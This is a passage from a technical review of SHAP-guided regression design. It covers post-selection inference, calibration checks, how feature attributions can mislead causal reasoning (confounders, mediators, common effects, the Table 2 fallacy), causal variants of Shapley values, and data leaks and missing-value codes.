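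If rows are scarce, one untouched sample can serve for both scoring and inference. The analyst uses it to score the regression fitted to the training rows, then fits a second regression with the same columns to the untouched rows to get p-values and confidence intervals. This works only if the analyst doesn't revise the model again after seeing either result.

The limit on rounds matters because a validation score becomes less reliable each time it is used to choose terms. Suppose adding a useless term changes the validation AUC by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.003. If the changes are independent, the best of 20 such terms will seem to add almost 0.006.

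### Two studies that selected features inside the development data

Two 2026 studies using NHANES, the American national health survey, took precautions to keep test data out of SHAP-based feature selection. Both used XGBoost as the final model, but the same precautions would apply to a regression.

In *Toward practical screening of mortality risk*, Lin, Lin and Chuang (2026) predicted death within five years for 9,957 adults aged 40 or over, using 134 variables. With all of them, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.866 in cross-validation and logistic regression had 0.858. They ranked the variables by mean absolute SHAP on the training rows of each of five folds and combined the rankings. Using the combined ranking and considering what a screening programme could realistically collect, they picked five variables: age, sex, physical activity and two blood markers of heart damage and strain. With these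 five, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.841 on a 30% test split.

Ranking features inside each fold keeps that fold's score free of leakage, but a later test on the same people can still be biased, because each person is in the training rows of four of the five folds and so contributes to the combined ranking. Lin and colleagues also trained on the 1999–2002 participants and tested on those from 2003–2004, with an AUC of 0.853, but the ranking seems to have used data from the 2003–2004 group too. The effect is probably tiny with predictors as strong as age. Setting the last survey cycle aside before the ranking would have removed the doubt.

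*Using Machine Learning to Investigate Predictors of Fasting Blood Glucose* repeated its whole pipeline, including the split and the SHAP selection, with ten random seeds. The final ten-feature model had an R² of 0.776 on the original split but averaged 0.746 over the ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.033, so the original split alone would have overstated the model's expected performance.

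The glucose study also avoided searching all pairs by choosing nine product terms in advance on biological grounds. SHAP selection kept one of them, the midpoint of a person's sleep multiplied by age, in all ten runs. Yet refitting without it lowered the average R² only from 0.7459 to 0.7456. When the researchers removed the strongest blood-sugar predictors from the data, SHAP selection did not keep the term in any run. Selection in all ten original runs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because any two of the training sets shared about 80% of their rows.

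### Checking the refitted model

**AUC and calibration.** The bank-account scorecard ranked people well but gave distorted probabilities, so the analyst should check both ranking (AUC) and calibration. To check calibration, the analyst fits a logistic regression to held-out outcomes with the model's predicted log-odds as the only feature. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, a common result of overfitting. The slope was 0.694 in the urinary microRNA study, so a patient the model placed 2 log-odds above the average would have been about 1.4 above it.

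The average level of the predictions also matters. In Lin and colleagues' test on the 2003–2004 participants, the slope was good, at 0.96, but the predicted log-odds were too high by 1.74 on average. Someone with a predicted risk of 40% would have had a real risk of about 10%. Much of this error probably came from giving deaths extra weight in training, as in the bank-account scorecard. Deaths made up 13% of the sample, and weighting them to balance the survivors adds about ln(87/13) = 1.9 to the log-odds. A logistic regression fitted without such weights avoids this error.

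**Coefficient signs.** A coefficient whose sign contradicts the SHAP plot needs an explanation, but it doesn't always mean the models disagree. In a regression with age and age squared, for example, neither coefficient alone gives the direction of the effect. It is safer to add up all the terms that involve a feature and draw the resulting curve over the boosted model's dependence plot. If the dependence plot rises with age and the regression's curve falls, a correlated column's coefficient may have absorbed the effect, or the trees may have fitted noise.

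**Collinearity.** A column correlated at 0.9 with one other column has a variance inflation factor of 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.3, so its standard error is 2.3 times as large as it would be without the correlation. This is harmless between a feature and its own hinge, as long as the analyst tests the two together. Between two different features, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure, it makes it hard to tell from the data which one should get the coefficient. Averaging them or dropping one usually gives a model that is easier to defend.

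**Stability of the terms.** Repeating an automatic design on bootstrap samples also shows how often each term is selected. *Prediction of pulmonary infection during chemotherapy in non-small cell lung cancer* recorded this frequency for every variable over 1,000 samples. *Human Cytomegalovirus Serostatus Defines Cytokine-Based Predictive Signatures in Sepsis* selected up to five immune markers for a logistic regression. It reported selection frequencies but no p-values, because the data had been used to choose the models.

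A lasso can select different features in different bootstrap samples. *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* (2026) started with four genes chosen by a lasso and repeated the selection in 500 bootstrap samples. Under one tuning rule, the lasso selected an average of 9.24 genes per sample, and the mean overlap (the number of genes in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.256. For comparison, two lists of five terms that share two have an overlap of 0.25.

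A term can also be stable but nearly useless, like the sleep product in the glucose study. In the PTSD study, the two leading genes appeared in 25 and 24 of 25 folds, although the model's AUC was only 0.593. The analyst should therefore check both how often a term appears and how much the held-out score drops without it.

**The remaining gap.** The share of the gap that the new terms have closed is

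(refitted regression − original regression) / (boosted model − original regression)

with all three scores from the same held-out rows. If the AUCs are 0.78, 0.74 and 0.80, the new terms have closed 0.04 of 0.06, or two thirds. With a gap of 0.008, as in the mortality study, this ratio would be mostly noise, and the plain differences with their margins of error are more informative. If the regression overtakes the boosted model on rows that played a part in the design, the analyst should suspect reuse of the data before celebrating.

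### Intervals and p-values after a search

Sample splitting is the simplest way to get valid p-values. The analyst designs the terms on one part of the data and fits the regression to the other, where the usual p-value formulas hold if the regression's own assumptions do. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026), a review of the same problem in particle physics, describes splitting as the oldest solution. As Neufeld and colleagues point out, the selection can be as informal as the analyst likes, so splitting suits terms that someone read off a plot.

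Refitting on only half of the rows makes standard errors about 1.4 times as large. The choice of terms can also depend on the split. According to *Post-selection Inference in Regression Models for Group Testing Data* (2025), different random splits can lead to very different models when the outcome is rare. Putting the same share of positive cases in each part helps a little.

*Conditional selective inference* uses all the rows both to select terms and to estimate their coefficients. It bases each interval on how the coefficient would vary across datasets in which the selection rule picked the same term. The interval is nearly the ordinary one if the term was selected by a wide margin, but it can be extremely wide if the term barely beat the next candidate. The method also requires an exact mathematical description of the selection rule, which isn't available when an analyst chooses terms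 by looking at dependence plots.

Intervals widened to cover every candidate at once, such as Bonferroni intervals, avoid this requirement if the list of candidates is complete. But Neufeld and colleagues show that they give the least protection when the analyst has picked the wrong candidate. In their simulation with one real effect, 90% Bonferroni intervals contained the true value of the selected effect 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the selected candidate was noise.

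Schemet and Friedrich-Welz (2026), in *Statistical inference after variable selection in Cox models*, compared several methods on simulated data with 75 to 800 rows. They used a lasso to choose the variables for a Cox regression, which models the time until an event such as death. Ordinary confidence intervals from refitting the chosen variables to the same rows tended to be too optimistic. Splitting the rows in half gave wider 90% intervals, with close to the right coverage from about 300 rows upwards. Conditional inference gave the widest intervals. These still contained the true value too rarely when the lasso's penalty was set by cross-validation, as most analysts set it, because the theory assumes a penalty fixed in advance.

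The debiased lasso did best overall. It corrects the lasso's shrinkage and gives a fairly short confidence interval, with close to the right coverage, for each coefficient in the full model. To use it in SHAP-guided design, the analyst would have to list every candidate hinge and product beforehand. If that is feasible, the boosted model is less useful.

Researchers have also developed intervals for the SHAP ranking. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) write in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that no method existed for mean absolute SHAP before theirs, and that plugging a fitted model into the formula gives biased estimates. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) covers a measure based on conditional SHAP and includes corrections for testing many features. Such intervals can show that the ninth and fifteenth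 features in a ranking are practically tied, but they give no information about the coefficient that either feature would get in a regression.

### A Bayesian regression with rules and Shapley values

Spadaccini and colleagues' own method, RuleSHAP, builds the uncertainty into the search. It is a linear regression whose columns are the original features plus thousands of yes/no rules from a random forest, such as "age above 52 and female". It works in these steps:

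1. Fit a regression on the original features alone and keep the residuals, so that the rules describe only what straight lines miss.
2. Fit a random forest to the residuals. Then fit a second forest to made-up outcomes, which are the first forest's predictions plus random noise, and take the rules from this second forest.
3. Fit a Bayesian regression to the real outcomes, using the features and the rules. Its *horseshoe prior* pulls weak coefficients almost to zero and leaves strong ones nearly alone.
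4. The Bayesian fit produces thousands of plausible sets of coefficients. Compute SHAP values from each set, which gives every person's SHAP value a 95% credible interval.

The made-up outcomes reduce double dipping because a rule that matches a chance pattern in the real outcomes is less likely to appear. Some double dipping remains because the predictions used to make those outcomes come from the same people. In simulations, RuleSHAP separated noise features from real ones better than two other Bayesian tree-based methods. However, it was conservative and missed a purely U-shaped effect in small samples.

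Spadaccini and colleagues applied the method to data from 10,000 participants in a Dutch health study, adding four columns of random noise as a check. None of the noise columns was significant. For cholesterol, they found an interaction between age and sex, and the difference between men and women was largest above age 52. An analyst could write this as a single column, a hinge at age 52 that applies only to women, and test it on new rows.

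The main obstacle is computing time. One fit took about six hours with 1,000 rows and almost five days with 5,000, although Spadaccini and colleagues used more simulation steps than most analyses would need. The fitted model has about 10,000 terms, so it can help in designing a readable regression but can't replace one.

### Intervals for explainable boosting machines

If an EBM's curves have trustworthy intervals, they can show which bends are real. These intervals usually come from refitting the EBM on many bootstrap samples, but *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* shows that this can fail badly. The paper proposes averaging the trees, whereas ordinary boosting adds them. The errors in each curve then approach a normal distribution as the sample grows, so a formula gives the interval's width.

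These results are for simulated data with 1,000 rows and a numeric outcome. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value, and the typical error is the root mean squared error:

| | Coverage | Average width | Typical error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped EBM, 5 features | 29% | 0.39 | 0.51 | 26 |
| New method, 5 features | 95% | 2.61 | 0.66 | 3 |
| Bootstrapped EBM, 20 features | 51% | 0.80 | 0.58 | 43 |
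| New method, 20 features | 95% | 3.90 | 1.00 | 12 |

The new intervals are five to seven times as wide, but some of the extra width reflects a noisier fit, since the new method's predictions are also less accurate. Even so, many analysts who saw the narrow bootstrap bands would have added hinges for bends that were not there.

If a straight line fits comfortably inside a curve's band, the data give little reason to add a hinge. If no straight line fits, a bend is worth trying, but the analyst still has to compute its p-value in the regression from rows that were not used to draw the curve. The method does not yet cover yes/no outcomes or interactions, so for a logistic regression the analyst still has to split the data or bootstrap the whole design process.

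## Why an attribution is not a causal effect

Without further assumptions, neither SHAP values nor regression coefficients measure what would happen if someone changed a feature. People still want to act on a regression once it predicts well on held-out data. A manager who sees a negative coefficient for discounts may stop offering them, and a doctor who sees a high SHAP value for blood pressure may assume that lowering it would save the patient.

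### Three questions about a feature

An analyst can ask how the model uses a feature, how the feature is associated with the outcome in the data, and how changing the feature would affect the outcome. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, describe a case in which the answers differ. An algorithm trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The data did contain this pattern, because an existing policy sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment.

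The model therefore predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Asthma was associated with survival, but it did not protect patients. A points score built from such a model would subtract points for asthma. A hospital that used the score to decide who needs intensive care would turn away some of the patients who need it most.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the three questions precise by defining when a feature is irrelevant in each sense:

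| Question | The feature is irrelevant if |
|---|---|
| What does the model do with it? | Changing this input never changes the model's output |
| How does it go with the outcome? | The feature and the outcome are statistically independent |
| What if someone changed it? | Setting the feature to any value leaves the distribution of the outcome the same |

The third definition uses the notation P(Y | do(X = x)), the distribution of the outcome Y after someone sets X to x. The ordinary P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among rows where X happened to equal x. In the asthma case, the two distributions differ greatly.

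Marginal SHAP deals with the first question, and conditional SHAP mixes in some of the second. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that most attribution methods become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions, which hold even more rarely.

### The subscriber-retention simulation

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* uses a simulation to show how treating attributions as causal effects can mislead. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues at Microsoft, including SHAP co-inventor Lundberg, generated 10,000 customers whose subscriptions were up for renewal. They gave XGBoost eight features: sales calls, interactions with the customer, the regional economy, time since the last upgrade, discount, monthly usage, ad spending and bugs reported. They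 withheld how much the customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer actually ran into.

Multiplying out their code gives this formula for renewal:

log-odds = 1.26 × need + 0.56 × usage + 0.7 × economy + 0.35 × discount − 0.0175 × bugs faced + 0.035 × sales calls + 0.105 × interactions + a bonus for a recent upgrade + a constant + noise

Ad spending and bugs reported are not in the formula, so changing either would not affect renewals. But the three features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values were discount, ad spending and bugs reported.

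| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP plot | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None |
| Discount | Larger discount, fewer renewals | Small and positive |
| Ad spending | More spending, more renewals | None |
| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive |
| Economy | Positive | Positive, and about the same size |

Customers who need the product more report a larger share of the bugs they meet. In the code, a customer whose need is 1 reports about 73% of them, and one whose need is −1 reports about 27%. Customers with greater need also use the product more, so they meet more bugs. Need strongly raises renewals, while each bug faced lowers the log-odds of renewal by less than 0.02, so the number of reports helps predict renewal mainly because it indicates need. Adding bugs would make renewal slightly less likely.

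The sales force gives larger discounts to customers who seem less interested. A customer whose need is 1 gets a 19% discount on average, and one whose need is −1 gets 31%. The extra 12 percentage points add about 0.04 to the second customer's log-odds, but the lower need subtracts 2.52. Need is not one of the trees' input features, so they attribute the difference to the discount and get the sign of its effect wrong.

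In the ad spending example, the analyst has all the relevant columns. The simulated company spends more on heavy users and on people who upgraded recently, and both groups renew more often. Ad spending summarises usage and upgrades in one number, so XGBoost, which favours simple models, uses it in place of some of the splits on those two features. This mistake is harder to catch than the one about bugs because the result is plausible. The company might discover it only after raising the advertising budget and seeing no extra renewals.

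Each sales call creates an interaction, and interactions also raise renewals. A model with both columns attributes much of a call's effect to the interaction. According to the code, a call also raises the customer's need for the product by 0.1. Its full effect is therefore roughly 0.035 + 0.105 + 0.126 = 0.27 in log-odds, nearly eight times its coefficient in the formula.

The SHAP curve for the economy is close to the true effect because the simulation draws the state of the economy independently of all other variables, including the hidden ones. The model therefore can't use another column as a proxy for the economy, or the economy as a proxy for another variable.

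The SHAP package can group features that carry the same information about the outcome. In this simulation, it groups ad spending with usage and upgrades, which is a useful warning. But discount and bugs reported look fairly independent of the other features, even though they are the two with an unmeasured confounder, which no plot of the measured features can reveal.

### Double machine learning

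Double machine learning estimates the effect of one chosen feature while adjusting for others. For ad spending it works like this:

1. Train a model to predict ad spending from the possible confounders, and keep the residuals.
2. Train a model to predict renewal from the same confounders, and keep those residuals too.
3. Regress the renewal residuals on the ad-spending residuals. The slope estimates the average effect of ad spending.

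The first set of residuals is the part of ad spending that usage, upgrades and the other features do not predict. If advertising caused renewals, customers who received more advertising than these features predict would renew more often than predicted. Dillon and colleagues found no evidence that they did (p = 0.85), which is the correct result here.

If both models in the first two steps are linear regressions, the slope in the third step equals the coefficient of ad spending in a regression that includes the confounders. Machine learning models can also adjust for curved effects of the confounders and interactions among them, which linear regressions would miss.

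Double machine learning does not solve the problem of hidden confounders. It still estimated a large negative effect for the discount after adjusting for all seven other measured features, because product need is unmeasured and affects both sets of residuals. For such cases, Dillon and colleagues recommend a randomised experiment, in which the company assigns discounts at random. Where this is impossible, an analyst can sometimes use partial randomness. For example, the company may introduce a discount in some regions before others, or offer it only to customers whose revenue is above a fixed cut-off, so that customers just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike.

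### How feature design can hide or invent an effect

Steps that improve a regression's predictions can also make its coefficients misleading as estimates of causal effects. The following invented examples use students' exam scores.

**A mediator** is a variable through which a feature has its effect. Suppose each hour of tutoring (T) leads a student to solve three more practice problems (M), and each problem adds two points to the exam score (Y):

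M = 3T + noise

Y = 2M + noise

An hour of tutoring (T) raises the score by 6 points. But a regression on both T and the number of problems solved (M) gives M a coefficient of 2 and T a coefficient of about zero, because tutoring makes no difference among students who solved the same number of problems. A well-fitted boosted model treats the features in the same way, so tutoring has SHAP values near zero and ranks last. An analyst can drop it without losing accuracy, and the school may conclude that tutoring is useless. Leaving out M instead gives T its full coefficient of 6, although the model then predicts less accurately.

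In data on 506 suburban areas of Boston, Zhao and Hastie found that houses further from the main employment centres had higher prices. But when they held the other features fixed in a random forest, predicted prices fell with distance. If location influences crime and other local conditions, the first pattern reflects the total effect of location and the second only its direct effect.

**A confounder** influences both the feature and the outcome. In another school, suppose motivation (C) leads students both to take more tutoring and to score higher:

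Y = T + 2C + noise

Suppose also that C is 0.5 higher, on average, for each extra hour of tutoring. With both features in the regression, T has its correct coefficient of 1. If the analyst drops C, the coefficient of T rises to 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, which doubles the apparent benefit of tutoring.

A SHAP ranking would not normally put this confounder below T, because C's coefficient is twice T's, and C's standard deviation must be at least half of T's for C to rise by 0.5 per unit of T. But a SHAP cut-off can still remove C if the dataset contains several near-copies of it. Suppose there are three, such as three questionnaires about motivation, and that T and C are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 0.6. Mean absolute SHAP is then 0.80 for T (tutoring) and 0.96 for the three questionnaires together, or 0.32 each if the trees use them equally. A cut-off of 0.50 removes all three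 questionnaires and keeps T.

Reshaping the confounder can bias the coefficient of T nearly as much. If the analyst replaces C with a column that is 1 for above-average motivation and 0 otherwise, the coefficient is 1.65. The column removes only about a third of the error because motivation still varies widely within each group. A threshold that reduces accuracy only slightly can therefore leave much of the confounding in place.

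**A common effect** is a variable that two others both influence. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) give an example in which patients eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates in grams + 40 × (1 if diabetic, 0 if not) + noise

Diabetes and breakfast are independent, and 15% of the patients have diabetes. Because the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 10, the correct model for diabetes is a logistic regression:

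log-odds of diabetes = −43.7 + 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrates

The negative coefficient makes a large breakfast look protective. For a patient with a glucose reading of 125 who ate 30 grams of carbohydrates at breakfast, the probability of diabetes is 81%, because such a small breakfast is unlikely to explain the reading. For a patient with the same reading who ate 90 grams, the probability is 0.03%, because the breakfast explains the reading without diabetes. The regression's diagnoses are correct, but eating more carbohydrates would not protect anyone from diabetes. The marginal SHAP plot for carbohydrates also slopes downwards, at −0.16 per gram.

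Selecting features by accuracy tends to bring in common effects, because the effects of an outcome are often its best predictors. In a second simulation, Martin and Haufe added BMI as a feature alongside blood glucose and average blood sugar. Higher BMI on its own was associated with more diabetes, but its Shapley values were negative overall once the calculation included the two blood measures.

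Choosing which rows to include can have the same result as adding a column. A lender knows repayment outcomes only for the applicants it approved. If approval depended on income and on a good impression at interview, approved applicants with low incomes must have made a better impression than most. Income may then seem less important for repayment than it is among all applicants.

Dillon and colleagues suggest that adjusting for a feature is generally safer than leaving it out when the right choice is unclear, because unnecessary adjustment tends to hide real effects, while failing to make a needed adjustment tends to produce spurious ones. This holds for mediators and confounders, but not for the breakfast example, where adjusting for glucose makes an effect appear where none exists.

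### Refitting as a regression does not cure this

Replacing the boosted model with a regression makes the model easier to read, which can encourage causal readings. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, simulated five features and fitted a linear regression:

prediction = 0.329x₁ + 0.323x₂ − 0.327x₃ + 0.342x₄ + 0.334x₅

The equation explained 94% of the variance, and its five coefficients are almost the same size. The features x₃, x₄ and x₅ do not cause the outcome, but nothing in the equation distinguishes them from the features that do.

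Epidemiologists have a name for one version of the mistake. Medical papers often describe the participants in their first table and list the coefficients of a regression in their second. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, explain why readers should not interpret all of those coefficients in the same way. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke:

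log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

They assume that age affects smoking, that age and smoking both affect the chance of HIV infection, and that all three affect stroke. The regression adjusts for smoking and age because they confound the effect of HIV on stroke, so β₁ is the total effect of HIV. But HIV mediates part of smoking's effect, so β₂ leaves out any strokes that smoking causes through HIV. Similarly, β₃ leaves out the effects of age that pass through smoking or HIV.

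Now suppose an unmeasured variable U affects both smoking and stroke:

| Coefficient | Without U | With U |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | Total effect | Total effect |
| Smoking | Direct effect only | Confounded by U |
| Age | Direct effect only | Biased, because smoking is a common effect of age and U |

Adjusting for smoking blocks the only path from U to HIV, so the coefficient for HIV is still correct, but the same adjustment distorts the coefficient for age. A regression can therefore give the correct effect for the feature it was designed to study but incorrect effects for all the others.

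Product terms have the same weakness. If the regression includes HIV × smoking, its coefficient correctly describes how the effect of HIV differs between smokers and non-smokers. But U may cause that difference, and then persuading people to stop smoking would not change how dangerous HIV is for them. A product chosen from a ranking of SHAP interaction values may therefore improve predictions on new data without representing a causal interaction.

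Sidebotham and Jones's weight model is a simpler example. If being male affects weight partly by making people taller, the coefficient for men includes this indirect effect in the model without height but not in the model with height. Neither coefficient is wrong, but a reader has to know which one the table contains.

Westreich and Greenland recommend reporting only the effect the study set out to estimate, or fitting a separate regression for each feature. In their example without U, the regression for smoking would leave out HIV, and the one for age would leave out both HIV and smoking. *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy* uses data on 2,963,888 births in California to illustrate the fallacy, which it describes as still common. DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy* shows it in a simple case, a regression of Y on X and a single confounder Z, where the coefficient of X may be causal but that of Z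 is not.

A SHAP-guided regression is more exposed to the Table 2 fallacy than most epidemiological studies. Those studies at least choose their adjustment variables to estimate the effect of one exposure, whereas a SHAP-based design chooses every column for its contribution to prediction, so the table may contain no coefficient that the model was built to estimate. Tennant (2020) made the general point that "interpretation needs more than transparency" in the subtitle of *Table 2 Fallacy*, a talk for the Royal Statistical Society.

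### Causal versions of Shapley values

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal SHAP on causal grounds, but the causes they mean are the numbers fed to the model. Their argument requires only that a program's inputs cause its output, which is always true. They state that they are not discussing causes outside the computer, where the outcome may even cause the features. For example, entering a larger breakfast into the diabetes model lowers the predicted risk. Marginal SHAP correctly reflects that effect on the prediction, but it does not measure how eating a larger breakfast would affect the patient.

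Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, incorporate causal knowledge by dropping the rule that equally informative features must share credit equally. Their version averages only over feature orders in which known causes come before their effects, rather than over every order, so a cause gets credit for whatever it predicts about later features. The analyst needs to know only part of the causal order.

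"Asymmetric Shapley values" tests its method on a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The method places age, sex, native country and race before marital status, education, occupation and the other features. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. Much of the association between sex and income runs through the later features, so the ordinary calculation had credited it to them.

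Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change how the calculation fills in unknown features. They define

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

which is the model's average output after someone sets the features in S to their values and the other features respond. If tutoring increases practice, setting tutoring to a high value also raises the number of problems in the calculation. If motivation causes both, setting tutoring leaves practice alone. Conditional SHAP cannot tell these situations apart because it uses only the correlation.

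For the tutoring model Y = 2M, take a student with one hour of tutoring and three solved problems more than average. The formulas of Heskes and colleagues divide the extra 6 points like this:

| Method | Tutoring | Practice problems |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | 6 |
| Causal Shapley values | 3 | 3 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 6 | 0 |

Only asymmetric Shapley values give tutoring its total effect of 6. Causal Shapley values give it half of that, because in half of the feature orderings the number of problems is already fixed when tutoring is added. So even with a correct causal diagram, a causal Shapley value is a share of credit, not the change an intervention would produce.

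Heskes and colleagues give an example with an XGBoost model of daily bike rentals in Washington. On a day in October and another in December, the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal SHAP values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal SHAP values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, since 13 °C is warm for December and cool for October. To compute the causal values, Heskes and colleagues had to specify that the season affects the weather, and whether correlated features at the same level of the causal ordering influence one another or share a hidden cause.

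Asymmetric values are more sensitive to mistakes in the causal order. Heskes and colleagues describe a model whose output is 1 when exactly one of two independent yes/no features is true. Each feature gets a Shapley value of ¼ when the output is 1. If the analyst declares that the first feature precedes the second, even though neither influences the other, the asymmetric values become 0 for the first and ½ for the second.

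Both methods also explain the model's output rather than the outcome. If the trees have learned that bug reports are associated with renewals, changing the number of reports changes the prediction, so bug reports still get credit even when the causal order among the measured features is correct. Martin and Haufe found the same problem in the breakfast example, where causal Shapley values still wrongly gave carbohydrates a negative role.

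Their own version, cc-Shapley, works with the outcome directly and treats the other features as set by intervention instead of observed. Setting a patient's glucose by hand breaks its link with breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates correctly get a value of zero. But the method requires the full causal diagram, assumes there are no hidden confounders, and fits two models for each feature and each set of other features. *Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the diagram from the data instead of requiring it in advance. However, data alone do not generally determine the direction of the arrows, and Frye and colleagues note that methods for discovering causal diagrams vary greatly in performance.

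### When a causal reading is defensible

Zhao and Hastie noticed that the formula for a partial dependence plot is the same as *back-door adjustment*, a standard formula for causal effects. The plot therefore shows a causal effect if the model is accurate and the other features are the right ones to adjust for. With a numeric outcome, this also applies to the SHAP curve of a feature that the trees treat additively, because that curve has the same shape as the partial dependence plot. With a yes/no outcome, the analyst should average predicted probabilities instead of log-odds to get the change in risk.

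For a regression coefficient or a SHAP curve to support a claim about a total effect, the analyst should be able to defend these conditions:

1. The claim concerns one feature, named in advance, and a change that someone could actually make to it.
2. Either someone assigned the feature at random, or the model includes enough measured variables to block every route by which a common cause could link the feature to the outcome.
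3. The model contains no effects of the feature, and no common effects that open a false route between it and the outcome.
4. People who are alike on the confounders still differ on the feature. If every unenthusiastic customer got a 30% discount, the data could not show how such customers respond to 10%.
5. The model fits the confounders closely enough, including their curves and thresholds.

Accuracy on held-out data is evidence only for the fifth condition. Judging the second and third requires knowing how the data arose, which the analyst can draw as a causal diagram and show to experts in the field. The analyst also uses the diagram to choose which columns to adjust for, keeping a confounder in the regression even if it ranks 40th by mean absolute SHAP and leaving out a mediator even if it ranks first.

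The boosted model is still useful for the fifth condition. If a SHAP plot shows that the effect of motivation is curved, adding a curved term to the regression removes confounding that a straight line would leave. Double machine learning can adjust for the curve without a plot. In a randomised experiment, the confounders matter less, and even comparing the group averages gives an unbiased estimate.

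Zhao and Hastie apply the back-door conditions to air pollution and house prices in the Boston data. They assume that pollution does not cause any of the other features and that those features account for all common causes of pollution and price. In both a random forest and a boosted model, predicted prices hardly changed until nitrogen oxides reached about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, then dropped. An analyst designing a regression would readily add a threshold there. Although Zhao and Hastie stated their assumptions and used more than one model, they write that it would take further investigation to tell whether the drop is causal or comes from remaining confounding.

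## What the exercise can teach about the data

SHAP plots can expose errors in a dataset and groups of rows that behave differently from the rest, but they cannot establish causes. An analyst who finds such a pattern still has to check whether it comes from the data or only from one boosted model.

### Leaks, missing-value codes and policy rules

A feature leaks the outcome if its value depends on what happened after the prediction would have been made. Suppose a lender's table includes the number of calls from the debt-collection department. This feature will probably rank first by mean absolute SHAP, and the model will do extremely well on held-out data, because those rows contain the leak too. For new applicants the number of calls is always zero, so the model will be far less accurate in use.

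Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, predict whether a shipment of medical supplies travels by air or by land and sea. They left out the freight cost because it reflects the mode already chosen. They also left out the price per pack, which had dominated their early models. That decision is more debatable, because the price is a legitimate predictor if the shipper knows it before choosing a mode. Both features would rank high in a SHAP plot, so to decide whether each is legitimate, the analyst has to find out when its value became known.

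Missing-value codes are easier to see. Suppose the lender's software enters 99 when a borrower's years of credit history are unknown. In the dependence plot, the dots run smoothly from 0 to about 25 years, and then there is a gap and a column of dots at 99.

The boosted model can separate the 99s with a single split, so it hardly suffers. A linear regression suffers badly. Say the known histories have a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 5, and a numeric outcome falls by 0.1 per year. If 10% of the borrowers have the code 99 and their average outcome is the same as everyone else's, then

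covariance = 0.9 × (−0.1 × 25) = −2.25

variance = 0.9 × 25 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (99 − 10)² = 735

slope = −2.25/735 = −0.003

Coding missing values as 99 shrinks the regression's slope by 97%. Part of the boosted model's lead therefore comes from a data-entry convention. The analyst can remove that part by blanking the 99s and adding a column that marks missing values.

Policies tend to create steps in the data at round numbers. Suppose the lender requires a guarantor for every loan above four times income. The default rate may drop just above 4, even though risk rises with loan size on both sides of the cut-off. A column for this drop will improve predictions while the rule is in force. If the lender abolishes the rule, the column will understate the risk of new loans above the cut-off, because they no longer need guarantors. The analyst can check this explanation by fitting the boosted model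 separately to loans made before and after the rule began. If the rule caused the step, it should appear only in the model fitted to the later loans.

### Subgroups and straight lines

*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) looks for subgroups by clustering rows on their SHAP values, as Lundberg and colleagues did with census data. The paper first tests this on 1,500 simulated rows with three classes. Rows in the third class had either a positive first feature and a negative second one, or the reverse. A plot of the raw data showed no clusters, but the SHAP values of a decision tree, XGBoost and a neural network all separated the two groups within the third class.

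Lin and Fukuyama's results on real patients are harder to interpret. The models used 39 features to predict whether someone was cognitively normal, was mildly impaired or had Alzheimer's disease. XGBoost's SHAP values formed many clusters, including two of Alzheimer's patients. An interview-based dementia rating contributed more to the predictions in one cluster, and a short memory and reasoning test contributed more in the other. Lin and Fukuyama suggest that treatments for each cluster might target what the corresponding test measures.

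There are good reasons to doubt this. The neural network's SHAP values showed a continuous progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's instead of separate clusters. Trees encourage clustering because they divide the data into boxes. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the network used only the 737 patients with complete records, while XGBoost could use all 2,422. Doctors also use tests like these to make the diagnosis, so both features may partly leak it.

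The freight data have a subgroup that is easier to check. In a random forest, shipments to Zambia, Zimbabwe, Mozambique, South Africa and Tanzania had SHAP values that pushed predictions towards surface transport, while those to Nigeria and Vietnam pushed towards air. Balfaqih and Arief think established roads from the ports of Durban, Beira and Dar es Salaam are the likely reason. Access to the sea does not explain the pattern, because Zambia and Zimbabwe are landlocked. Someone who ships goods in the region could confirm the role of the roads, and an analyst could then try a regression with one column for the group instead of five. Fourteen of the 38 countries have fewer than 20 shipments each, so a SHAP value near zero for one of those may only mean that the trees had too little data.

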